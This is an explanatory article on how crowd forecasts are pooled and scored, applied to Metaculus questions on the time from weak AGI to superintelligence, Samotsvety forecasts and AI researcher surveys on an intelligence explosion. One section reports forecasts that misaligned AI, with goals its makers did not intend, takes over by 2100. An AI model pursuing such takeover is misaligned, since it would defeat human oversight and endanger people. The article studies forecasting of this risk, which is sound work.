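# What crowd forecasts of rapid AI progress show about forecasters' beliefs

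## How a crowd forecast is made and what it leaves out

A crowd forecast is a single number or probability curve computed from many people's separate forecasts. In a famous early example from 1907, the English scientist Francis Galton analysed a contest at a livestock show where visitors had guessed the weight of an ox, and their pooled guess was within 1% of the truth. Economists have pooled forecasts of growth and inflation since the 1960s. More recently, people have asked crowds when AI will match humans across most cognitive work (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) and how long it will then take to far exceed the best humans at nearly all tasks (superintelligence). Researchers call the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff, which counts as fast if it takes months and slow if it takes many years.

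A planner may read that forecasters expect a takeoff of about two years without seeing any of the individual forecasts behind that figure or the reasons for them. The forecasters also differ from one source to another. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, while other studies recruit domain experts or superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions.

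### Three ways to pool

Metaculus takes each person's latest forecast, gives newer forecasts more weight, and reports the median, the value with half the weight on either side. In an example on its help page, Alex gives an event 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, so the community forecast is 60%. When Bailey withdraws, it falls to 50%, although neither Alex nor Cedar has changed their mind.

The arithmetic mean adds the forecasts and divides by their number, which gives 53.3% for the same three people. The geometric mean of odds takes more steps. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it fails to happen, so 80% is 4 to 1. The forecaster's odds go into a product, and the root of that product converts back into a probability:

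odds of person i: oᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)

pooled odds: O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability: P = O / (1 + O)

For Alex, Bailey and Cedar the odds are 4, 1.5 and 0.25, and their geometric mean gives a forecast of 53.4%, almost exactly the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. The two rules differ more near 0% and 100%. *aggregating forecasts*, a short online comment, pools an 80% and a 99% forecast of rain into 95.2%, where the arithmetic mean is 89.5%. If an outsider puts an event at 10% and an insider puts it at 0.1%, the arithmetic mean is about 5%, and it barely changes if the insider drops to 0.01%. The forecast from the geometric mean of odds falls from 1% to 0.3%. This sensitivity helps if the insider knows something but hurts if the insider is careless, since one person who answers exactly 0% makes the pooled forecast 0%.

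Taking the arithmetic mean of people's probabilities pushes the result towards 50%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues explained why in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014): random errors in forecasts near 0% or 100% have more room towards the middle than away from it. The median avoids this effect. For ordinary quantities, the choice between them often matters little. In *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022), the median beat the mean in 50.4% of forecasting contests.

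### When averaging helps

An exact identity explains much of the appeal of crowds. If the crowd's forecast is the arithmetic mean, then

(crowd's error)² = average of the members' squared errors − variance of their forecasts

The variance can't be negative, so the crowd's squared error never exceeds the average of its members' squared errors. Suppose the truth is 100, nine people guess 101 and one guesses 200. The average squared error is 1,000.9, the variance is 882.1, and the crowd's squared error is the difference, 118.8. But the crowd's guess is 110.9, and nine of its ten members guessed closer to the truth.

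Real crowds show the same pattern in a milder form. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, analyzed almost 10,000 forecasting rounds from a long-running survey of professional economists. The crowd beat all of its members in under 2% of rounds and most of them in under 70%. Crowd errors also tended to be larger when the economists disagreed more, so diversity of opinion isn't a sign that the average is good.

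A more lenient test compares the crowd with one member drawn at random. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, call a crowd wise if its expected squared error is lower than that member's. They found that crowds usually pass even when members are biased, because averaging reduces scatter and this gain usually outweighs the remaining bias. But a crowd can pass this test and still be too inaccurate for planning. If members underestimate the time to takeoff by five years on average, the crowd's forecast will be about five years off, even if it is better than a randomly chosen member's.

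How much averaging reduces scatter depends on whether forecasters' errors are independent. If n forecasters have equally noisy errors, and the errors of any two have correlation r, the variance of their average is r + (1 − r)/n as a share of one forecaster's variance. With a hundred forecasters, that share is 1% if their errors are independent. If r = 0.3, it is about 31%, and adding more forecasters can never bring it below 30%. Forecasters of AI read many of the same essays and look at one another's numbers, so some correlation seems certain. Metaculus hides its community figure when a question first opens, to keep the earliest forecasts from anchoring later ones, but forecasters see it after that. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* cites studies in which exchanging estimates improved people's judgment and others in which it produced herding.

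### Keeping score

Crowds also do better if their members have learned from past mistakes, and for that someone has to score them. The standard tool is the Brier score, the squared gap between a probability p and the outcome x, where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − x)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus' community forecast averaged 0.108.

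The squaring makes the Brier score what statisticians call a proper rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a simpler rule that awards points equal to the probability a forecaster gave to the correct outcome. Under that rule, someone who believes 70% and reports q can expect 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) points, which increases with q, so they do best by reporting 100%. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, reporting 100% gives them an expected score of 0.30, compared with 0.21 for reporting 70%.

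None of this works until a question is resolved. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, notes that most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, the research programme associated with superforecasting, ran for one to six months. Its participants could make a forecast, see the result, and try again within the year. Someone who forecasts the length of a takeoff has to wait for AGI to arrive, and then for the takeoff itself, to see the result.

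Muehlhauser tried to learn from older long-range forecasts but learned little, partly because so many were too vague to judge. One from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It had no resolution criteria, the rules for settling a question, so it is unclear whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would have counted. Questions about AGI and superintelligence need careful criteria to avoid the same problem.

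There is a little direct evidence on the accuracy of long-range forecasts. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists on which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not on which borders would change, and accuracy fell faster with distance on subjects where expertise had given no early advantage. The researchers acknowledge small samples and a flawed probability scale. They also chose slow-moving variables to give the forecasters a fair chance. Takeoff is much harder to forecast because it has never happened, so there is no base rate to start from.

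### Scoring without an answer

When no fact can settle a question in time, one proposed substitute is intersubjective resolution, which settles it by what a panel later says or by what other forecasters predict. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends it as a supplement to ordinary scoring. The best-developed version is in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021). An organiser splits forecasters with strong records into two separate teams and asks each person to predict the other team's median. Closer predictions earn larger prizes.

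Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting pandemic deaths over the next century, with a prize if all three agree. They could all write 0 without doing any work, or all write 500 million after serious modelling. In either case none of them would gain by deviating alone, so the prize by itself gives them no reason to do the work. Agreeing on 0 stops being stable if Bob and Charlie know that one participant always does the work, and if everyone expects people who do the work to reach the same answer. The second assumption is a strong one for a question on which informed people disagree by a factor of thirty.

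Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring by asking 1,284 online participants to forecast COVID-19 cases, the weather, oil prices and other matters that would be settled within about four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to be told that prizes would depend on their Brier score, on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters, or on chance. On the main measure of accuracy, the first two groups were indistinguishable and both beat the third. On a second measure, covering the full range of each forecast, the Brier group did slightly better than the reciprocal group. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a later review, calls the results very promising but points out that the experiment was closer to a related method than to reciprocal scoring itself.

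The result is encouraging evidence that the scheme motivates effort. It is weaker evidence that forecasts on distant questions are accurate, because the panel can share a mistake, and the scheme then rewards people for repeating it. The scheme also discourages forecasters from using private knowledge. A forecaster who alone has read an obscure article scores best by ignoring it, since the other team won't have taken it into account. Karger and colleagues answer that this is rare when teams are large. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. That reasoning doesn't apply to an unpublished result inside an AI company, because outside forecasters don't each have an independent chance of finding it.

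### Two crowds at 22 months

Even a well-run crowd can produce a forecast that none of its members believes. Suppose a hundred people forecast how long takeoff will last, and all say about 22 months. In a second crowd, fifty people say 4 months and fifty say 120. Answers to such questions range from weeks to decades, so analysts often average them on a logarithmic scale, which is the same as taking the geometric mean. For the second crowd that is √(4 × 120), or 21.9 months. The two crowds therefore get nearly the same forecast, though nobody in the second expects a takeoff of about that length.

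A third crowd makes the trouble plainer. Everyone in the unsure crowd gives even odds to 4 months and to 120.

| Crowd | Each member's view | Log-scale average | Arithmetic mean | Median | Middle half of pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 22 months | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 only |
| Split | half say 4, half say 120 | 22 | 62 | anything from 4 to 120 | 4 to 120 |
| Unsure | even odds on 4 and 120 | 22 | 62 | anything from 4 to 120 | 4 to 120 |

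The median doesn't solve this problem, because adding one person to the evenly split crowd would move it to either 4 or 120, depending on which side that person agrees with.

The spread distinguishes the agreed crowd from the other two, and Metaculus publishes the 25th and 75th percentiles beside its median for questions about dates and quantities. The tails of a forecast matter too. *Metaculus and medians*, a blog post about the 2022 monkeypox outbreak, calculated the mean of a community forecast whose median was about 248,000 infections. The mean was about 1.7 million, because the crowd had put a 10% chance on 5 million or more.

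Readers can't tell from the pooled spread whether a crowd is split into two confident camps or made up of forecasters who are each unsure. They need the individual forecasts, which form two clusters in the split crowd. The difference matters because at least half of the split crowd is badly wrong and doesn't know it, and its two halves may have something to learn from each other. Forecasters in the unsure crowd have already allowed for both possibilities.

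Even individual forecasts don't include the reasons behind them, so a reader also needs the forecasters' written rationales. Suppose thirty of the fifty people at 4 months expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI. The other twenty have noticed that the question sets a low bar for superintelligence, and think a system will meet it soon after AGI without much else changing. Only the thirty are forecasting the upheaval that a planner has in mind. The agreement among the hundred people at 22 months could also be misleading, since they may have copied one published estimate. These problems apply to real questions, including Metaculus's question on the time from a weak form of AGI to superintelligence.

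Forecasters' reasons also matter for how to pool their forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues argue that a simple average is enough if forecasters have much the same information and make random errors in turning it into numbers. If they know different things, a good aggregate has to combine what they know, which a simple average doesn't do.

### Probability, reasons and cruxes

A reader may want to know a forecaster's probability, the reasons for it, and what would change the forecaster's mind. Tournaments have mostly collected probabilities. Metaculus encourages people to explain their forecasts in comments, according to its *Less Noise, More Truth*, but doesn't require it. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*) that the earlier tournaments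 didn't look at the quality of explanations, and that a policymaker will find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from a group of people recruited online.

A forecaster's reasons may not show what would change their mind, because they can list six considerations without indicating which matters most. Researchers therefore also ask for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's forecast on a larger question. Suppose Dana and Eli both see a 30% chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, and a 25% chance that AI systems will complete a year-long research project without human help by some fixed date. Dana would raise her takeoff forecast to 60% if the systems succeeded and lower it to 20% if they didn't. Weighted by probability, those two forecasts must average to her current one (0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 20 = 30). Eli would move only to 33% or 29%, because his doubts concern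 the supply of chips. Their pooled forecast today is 30%, which doesn't reveal this difference. If the systems succeed, it will rise to 46.5%, almost entirely because of Dana's change.

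## Metaculus on the time from weak AGI to superintelligence

By October 2026, 357 people on Metaculus had forecast how long it will take to get from weak AGI to superintelligence, and their median was 28.1 months. Metaculus sets a specific and fairly low bar for weak AGI, so this median isn't necessarily the time between human-level AI and something far beyond it. The site hadn't yet counted any system as meeting that bar.

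### The four questions

Metaculus users write questions as well as answering them. The user Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for the date of weak AGI (question 3479). Question 5121 asks for the date of general AI, which has a higher bar. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, a forum post, lists the tests that a system must pass for each:

| | Weak AGI | General AI |
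|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to unmask the machine |
| Written tests | 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests common sense through ambiguous pronouns; 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | At least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on MMLU, a set of academic exam questions; 90% on interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with one attempt at each |
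| Action | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, or do something equivalent |

A general AI also can't be a bundle of specialised programs. It has to be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for example, or report its progress while it builds the car. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money prediction market, gives three ways to settle it. Someone can demonstrate a system that passes every test, or its developers can credibly state that it would. If neither happens, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses can decide by majority vote. Only the first way requires a system to actually build the model car, so forecasters have to guess how lenient a committee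 would be as well as how good robots will get.

The other two questions are about the time between weak AGI and superintelligence. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, the user casens (2021) asked how many months would pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI (question 9062), defined as a system that can do any task humans could do in 2021, including physical tasks, at least as well as the best humans in that field. Barnett (2020), in *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, had already asked about the time from weak AGI to a superintelligent oracle (question 4123), an AI that answers questions but doesn't act in the world.

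### How the forecasts moved

The median time to superintelligent AI fell by a third in two years.

| Date | Median (months) | Middle half (months) | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 42.2 | 12.1 to 141.6 | 283 |
| July 2025 | 29.9 | 8.2 to 120 | 320 |
| Late October 2025 | 32.8 | 9.5 to 135 | 332 |
| By October 2026 | 28.1 | 8.5 to 117 | 357 |

The median didn't fall steadily, and in spring 2026 it was back up to 34.5 months, with 339 forecasters. These changes are small compared with the spread of the forecasts. The upper end of the middle half was about 12 times the lower end in November 2024 and about 14 times by October 2026, so the forecasters didn't move closer to agreement despite two years of news about AI.

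The probability of a very long gap even rose for a while. In November 2024, forecasters on casens's Metaculus question gave a 10.7% chance that superintelligence would arrive more than 600 months (fifty years) after weak AGI. By July 2025, that chance had risen to 12.1%, although the median had fallen by a year. A planner who saw only the median would have concluded that the crowd had become more confident of a quick takeoff.

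Forecasters expect an oracle sooner than superintelligent AI. The median for Barnett's question was 19.7 months in December 2024, 19.1 in February 2025 and 22.4 in late October 2025, when it was about ten months shorter than the median for superintelligent AI. That order makes sense, since an oracle doesn't need a body, and it suggests that forecasters respond to definitions. However, the two crowds differed, as 240 people had answered the oracle question and 332 the other one.

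The starting date has also moved. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, the Metaculus median for AGI went from 50 years away in 2020 to under ten years away by 2025. The Metaculus median for weak AGI then moved later. It was in 2026 as of February 2025, February 2027 as of June 2025, April 2027 as of September 2025, and June 2028 as of June 2026. From mid-2025 to mid-2026, weak AGI therefore stayed 19 to 24 months away. By October 2026 the median had moved earlier, to 3 September 2027, based on about 1,800 forecasters.

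The question was still open at that point, and two of its tests help to explain why. In a February 2026 post reported by the news aggregator Blockchain News, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick said the Atari game was the only test left. He evidently didn't think the SAT test was an obstacle, but some traders on the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* did. In the comments, they doubted that any developer would remove SAT questions from its training data just to satisfy Metaculus. The market's creator chose to rely on expert consensus instead of the strict criteria.

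These technicalities affect the interval. If the weak AGI question settles only when someone chooses to train a system on an old video game, AI may already be much stronger than the four tests require. The remaining time to superintelligence could then be short for a reason unrelated to the speed of progress.

### Superintelligence before general AI

In late October 2025 the median date for weak AGI was 27 September 2027. Adding the median interval of about 33 months gives the middle of 2030 for superintelligence. But the median date for general AI was June 2033. Together, the forecasts seemed to put superintelligence three years before general AI, even though a system that matches the best humans at every task should be able to assemble a model car, as the general AI question requires.

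This mismatch had been around for years. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* found a 57-month gap between the forecast dates for weak and general AI, while the interval question had a median of 25.8 months. In an older set of forecasts, general AI came eleven years after weak AGI, but superintelligence came only about ten months after weak AGI. The post treats general AI and superintelligence as the same endpoint, but superintelligence requires more, so the forecasts were harder to reconcile than the post suggested.

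One of its readers pointed out that medians don't add. Even if every forecaster is consistent, the median date for weak AGI plus the median interval needn't equal the median date for superintelligence. Three invented forecasters show how far apart the two can be:

| Forecaster | Weak AGI | Months to superintelligence | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | January 2027 | 120 | January 2037 |
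| Goran | January 2036 | 12 | January 2037 |
| Hana | January 2028 | 36 | January 2031 |
| Median | January 2028 | 36 | January 2037 |

Adding the first two medians gives January 2031, six years earlier than the median of the dates the three expect. Farah thinks weak AGI is a low bar, so she expects it soon and superintelligence much later. Goran thinks a system able to pass all four tests would already be close to superintelligence, so he expects weak AGI late and superintelligence soon after.

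How much of the actual mismatch this explains depends on how the two forecasts are related. If the people who expect weak AGI latest also expect the slowest takeoff, so that everyone has the same rank on both questions, the medians add exactly and the contradiction is real. If the two forecasts are independent, the medians need not add, because a long delay in either weak AGI or the interval after it is enough to prevent superintelligence by mid-2030.

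For a rough estimate, we can fit skewed curves to the October 2025 quartiles for the weak AGI date and for the interval, and assume that the two are independent. The chance of superintelligence by mid-2030 is then only a little over a third, and the median date is around the middle of 2033. That date is almost the same as the crowd's median for general AI, so the three-year contradiction could come entirely from adding medians. The near-match would still need explaining, because superintelligence should take longer than general AI. But the published medians and quartiles are not enough to tell whether the forecasts are independent.

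The crowds also differ. In October 2025 the interval question had 332 forecasters, while about 1,700 had answered the weak AGI question and 1,800 the general AI question. Even if all 332 had also forecast the date of general AI, they would have been fewer than one in five of the people behind that median. People who think superintelligence is far-fetched may also have been less likely to answer the interval question. Another reader of the post noted that it is hard to keep every forecast up to date. Someone might move their date for weak AGI earlier after a new model comes out and forget to update their other forecasts. Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

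The post calls the Metaculus questions prediction markets, and one reader wondered whether forecasters were missing arbitrage opportunities. In a market, a trader who spotted inconsistent prices could bet against both and profit when they converged. Metaculus forecasters earn scores instead of trading. The interval question is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2200, so they have little reason to fix an inconsistency soon.

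The third possibility is that people had different kinds of system in mind for the two questions. The robot test is widely seen as the hardest part of the general AI question. A forecaster could read that question literally and expect a long wait for a robot that can assemble a model car, but answer the superintelligence question with brilliant software in mind. This would be a mistake, because the definition of superintelligent AI includes physical tasks, though the question's title doesn't mention them. People who discuss Metaculus disagree about how closely forecasters stick to the criteria. Some think forecasters are used to noticing where the criteria differ from the title, while others suspect that their general impression of "AGI" strongly influences their forecasts.

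By October 2026 the mismatch had shrunk. Adding 28.1 months to the median for weak AGI gave early January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI, 8 November 2030. Most of the change came from the general AI question, whose median had been February 2033 in June. Forecasters may have become more optimistic about robots, or about the committee. Given the effect of adding medians, a ten-month difference in this direction is no longer good evidence that forecasters are inconsistent.

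### Reasons behind the interval

The interval question had 51 comments and 357 forecasters by October 2026, so at most one in seven forecasters explained themselves there. The oracle question had 36 comments and 240 forecasters a year earlier. Commenters chose to write, so they are not a random sample of the crowd.

Votes on key factors are no better a guide to forecasters' beliefs. Metaculus lets users list factors that might influence a forecast and vote on how strong they are. In late October 2025, the factor with the most votes on Anthony's question was a Chinese war over Taiwan, with 27. It was labelled as making weak AGI arrive earlier, which is strange because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and a war there would probably delay AI. An AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna, apparently a joke, had 22 votes. Chip export controls and delays to power-grid permits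 had none.

Forum discussions of these questions contain better arguments, though they come from critics as well as forecasters. The main argument for a short interval is that AI will automate AI research. A system that can do every kind of intellectual work a human can do can also do AI research, probably faster than people, and this could set off an intelligence explosion. In a separate pilot study, forecasters were asked directly about the possibility of automated AI research.

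The argument is stronger for general AI than for weak AGI. None of the four weak AGI tests involves research, or even a long piece of work, so a system could pass them all and contribute nothing to its own improvement. The argument therefore supports a short interval only if the first system to pass has many abilities that the tests don't measure. That may well be true, especially if the Atari game delays the question's resolution long enough for AI to gain those abilities.

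Critics who call weak AGI a low bar assume the opposite. They argue that the criteria, apart from the Turing test, are narrow tasks, and that training a system on narrow tasks is much easier than creating a general intelligence. The first system to pass would then probably fall short of AGI, and the interval should include the time from that system to human-level AI. On this view, a median of 28 months is a forecast of very fast progress, because it would have to cover both the rest of the way to AGI and the takeoff.

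Others extrapolate from benchmark scores. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 22% of the APPS programming problems, and its later GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, just below the 90% average that the general AI question requires. In early 2025 it was reasonable to infer that AI would soon pass the written tests and would meet the robot requirement last. Extrapolation works well for a test with a score and a threshold, but it is much less useful for the second half of the interval, because no series of scores ends at superintelligence.

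Physical bottlenecks are the main argument for a long interval. Robots have lagged behind software, and faster AI research still needs chips, data centres and electricity. These constraints would delay superintelligent AI more than an oracle, because superintelligent AI must match the best humans at physical tasks. This could explain the longer median for superintelligent AI, but so could several other things.

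Most of these arguments depend on what the forecaster takes weak AGI to be. Someone who expects AI to automate research might answer 6 months if the first weak AGI is already a capable researcher, but 60 months if it is a chatbot that has learned an Atari game.

### A different crowd and ten times the risk

The answer also depends on who is in the crowd. Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters with strong records on Metaculus and similar sites. In 2022, eleven of its members estimated a 25% chance that misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers didn't intend) would take over by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe. At the time, the Metaculus figure for an AI catastrophe was 2 to 2.5%.

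Some of this gap comes from the wording. The Metaculus figure came from a chain of questions, including whether a global catastrophe would be due to AI and whether an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people. Samotsvety's event is broader, because an AI could take over without killing that many. In June 2026 the Metaculus forecasts for those two questions were 25% and 30%, which multiply to 7.5%. That still has to be multiplied by the probability of a global catastrophe, and if that were 30%, the result would be 2.25%. The chain also multiplies medians from different crowds, 468 people for one question and 329 for the other, which raises the same difficulty as adding medians.

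Samotsvety also pooled its forecasts differently. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the group trims extreme forecasts and takes the geometric mean of the odds. Individual forecasts of takeover ranged from 3% to 91.5%, so the group's 25% was far from a consensus, even among eleven people who had discussed the subject together.

Many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, worry about AI risk, and some Samotsvety members came from it. The group therefore published a second aggregate for the five members who hadn't been highly engaged in the movement before joining Samotsvety. They gave a 14% chance of AI takeover, a little over half the full group's forecast. But they gave a higher chance of transformative AI, which would change the economy as profoundly as the industrial revolution did, by 2100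 (86%, compared with 81% for the full group).

One argument for trusting Samotsvety is that its members had done more work. Most had read, or at least skimmed, a long report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, and they discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. The forecast's organiser guessed that fewer than 20% of Metaculus's AI forecasters had done the equivalent. He also thought that Metaculus rewarded shallow forecasts on many questions. These are reasons to take the group seriously, but he was comparing his own team with a rival. People who read the same report and discuss it together are also likely to share its mistakes.

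Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, combined several forecasts of AI timelines in a 2023 review. Among the judgement-based forecasts, it gave Metaculus a weight of 0.23 and Samotsvety a higher weight. In an update for that review, Samotsvety put the chance of AGI or transformative AI by 2030 at about 28%, with a median date around 2043. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, this was towards the early end of such forecasts but broadly in line with other early ones. Samotsvety stood out much more for its views on the danger of advanced AI than for its timelines.

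A better forecasting record doesn't settle which crowd to believe. Metaculus once published a second aggregate that gave more weight to its stronger forecasters. Its average log score on yes-or-no questions was 0.438 at resolution, compared with 0.426 for the ordinary community forecast (higher is better). The improvement was small and came on questions that had already been resolved, and no one has a record of that kind on AI takeover.

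## Surveys of AI researchers on an intelligence explosion

People who build AI may know more than the Metaculus crowd about whether AI could speed up its own development. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has led four rounds of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI and asked researchers directly about an intelligence explosion. In 2023 the median respondent thought the argument for one had about an even chance of being right. But the median estimate was a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of matching them.

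### Who answered

The rounds took place in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the middle two. The summer 2022 round went to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) took part. The October 2023 round added three more conferences and a journal, and 2,778 people (15%) took part. More than 1,000 researchers answered the fourth round in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. In that round, the median date for AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem was about 2054, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

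A 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size, but it could bias the results if the people who answered think differently from those who didn't. Grace and colleagues paid participants and revealed little about the subject in the invitation. They also found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but they could only compare groups using information they had for everyone on the mailing list, such as where people had published. The comparison can't show whether people with particular opinions about AI were less likely to respond.

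Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), was among the roughly 20,000 people invited to take the 2023 survey. He declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took the perspective of people who fear an AI apocalypse, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. But 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, up from 73% in 2022.

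The mix of respondents also affects a survey's forecast date. In all three rounds from 2016 to 2023, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected human-level AI significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America.

### After human-level AI

High-level machine intelligence, the survey's term for human-level AI, exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a much higher bar than weak AGI on Metaculus. Grace's team asked respondents three questions about what would follow if high-level machine intelligence had been reached.

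One question asked respondents how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. According to the argument, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, they will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. This loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The other two questions each asked for a probability 2 and 30 years after human-level AI, one that technological progress would speed up dramatically and the other that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions.

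| Question | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 and 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The intelligence explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Progress speeds up dramatically within 2 years | 20% | 20% |
| Progress speeds up dramatically within 30 years | 80% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better at all professions within 2 years | 10% | 10% |
| AI is vastly better at all professions within 30 years | 50% | 60% |

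Someone can accept the argument that the loop "could" make progress ten times faster and still think that shortages of chips or slow experiments will probably prevent it. The argument's 50% median is therefore not the same as a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion. The argument also assumes that AI is doing nearly all research, while human-level AI in the survey only has to be feasible. Companies might take years to build and deploy enough human-level AI to do that research.

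Even so, the medians are fairly consistent with each other. If the chance of a dramatic speed-up rises smoothly from 20% after two years to 80% after thirty, it would be roughly 35% to 40% after five years, a little below the "even chance" category. The median respondent therefore seems to expect the speed-up, but probably not within five years.

The medians also hardly changed in seven years. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the forecast date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier, yet none of the medians in the table changed. Researchers may consistently think that the speed of a takeoff doesn't depend on when it starts. Or they may be choosing round numbers without much thought, in which case the median can stay at 10% or 20% while many individual answers change.

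The median for the argument doesn't show whether researchers agree or fall into opposing camps, but answers to another question suggest that many of them are individually unsure, more than they are split into two confident camps. When Grace's team asked how good or bad human-level AI would be in the long run, 64% gave some probability both to an extremely good outcome and to an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. These answers don't show whether the researchers are equally unsure about the speed of a takeoff.

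The researchers expect a much slower takeoff than the Metaculus crowd does. Their median probability of AI that is vastly better than humans at all professions is 10% after 2 years and 60% after 30. A smooth curve through these medians reaches 50% after 20 to 25 years, depending on its shape. At 28 months, the Metaculus median in October 2026, the curve is at about 11%.

The gap is more surprising because the Metaculus interval starts at weak AGI, so it should be longer. Part of the gap could come from the endpoints, since the Metaculus interval ends with a system at least as good as the best humans and the survey's ends with one that is vastly better. The researchers also answered three years earlier. Neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap between two decades and two years.

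### Tasks, occupations and a gap of 69 years

Grace's team asked about the date of human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents forecast when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others forecast the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The two groups' dates are decades apart. They should be close, because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

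| Round | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks, and AI Impacts counted 774 answers to the question about occupations. The forecast for all tasks moved by 13 years after the launch of ChatGPT and the rest of that year's news. The gap between the forecast dates for tasks and occupations was about five times as large.

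Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but two differences in the questions may contribute. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that human scientific activity would continue without major disruption, which rules out some reasons for delay. Before forecasting the automation of all occupations, people had to predict when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Having just thought of such a job, people probably chose later dates than they would have when thinking about tasks in general.

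Answers to another question from Grace's team favour the earlier date. The team asked researchers how far their own areas had come towards human-level performance since they started working in them. Extrapolating from the answers gave a median of 19 more years, which is much closer to the 24 years respondents gave for all tasks than to the 93 they gave for all occupations. The method is rough, because it ignores any acceleration and assumes that other areas will progress as fast as the respondent's own.

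AI researchers' forecasts of when their own job will be automated are especially relevant to an intelligence explosion, because the feedback loop depends on automating AI research. Between 2016 and 2023, respondents' forecasts moved later for surgeons, salespeople and truck drivers, but earlier for AI researchers.

### Years or probabilities

Grace's team also tested the format of the timing questions, this time by random assignment. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and gave the years, for example the number of years until a 50% chance of human-level AI. The other half received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave the probabilities.

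In October 2023, respondents asked to supply years gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, while those asked to supply probabilities gave it a 50% chance by 2057. The question format alone moved the date by 17 years. The two groups therefore disagree about whether human-level AI will probably have arrived by any year in between, such as 2045.

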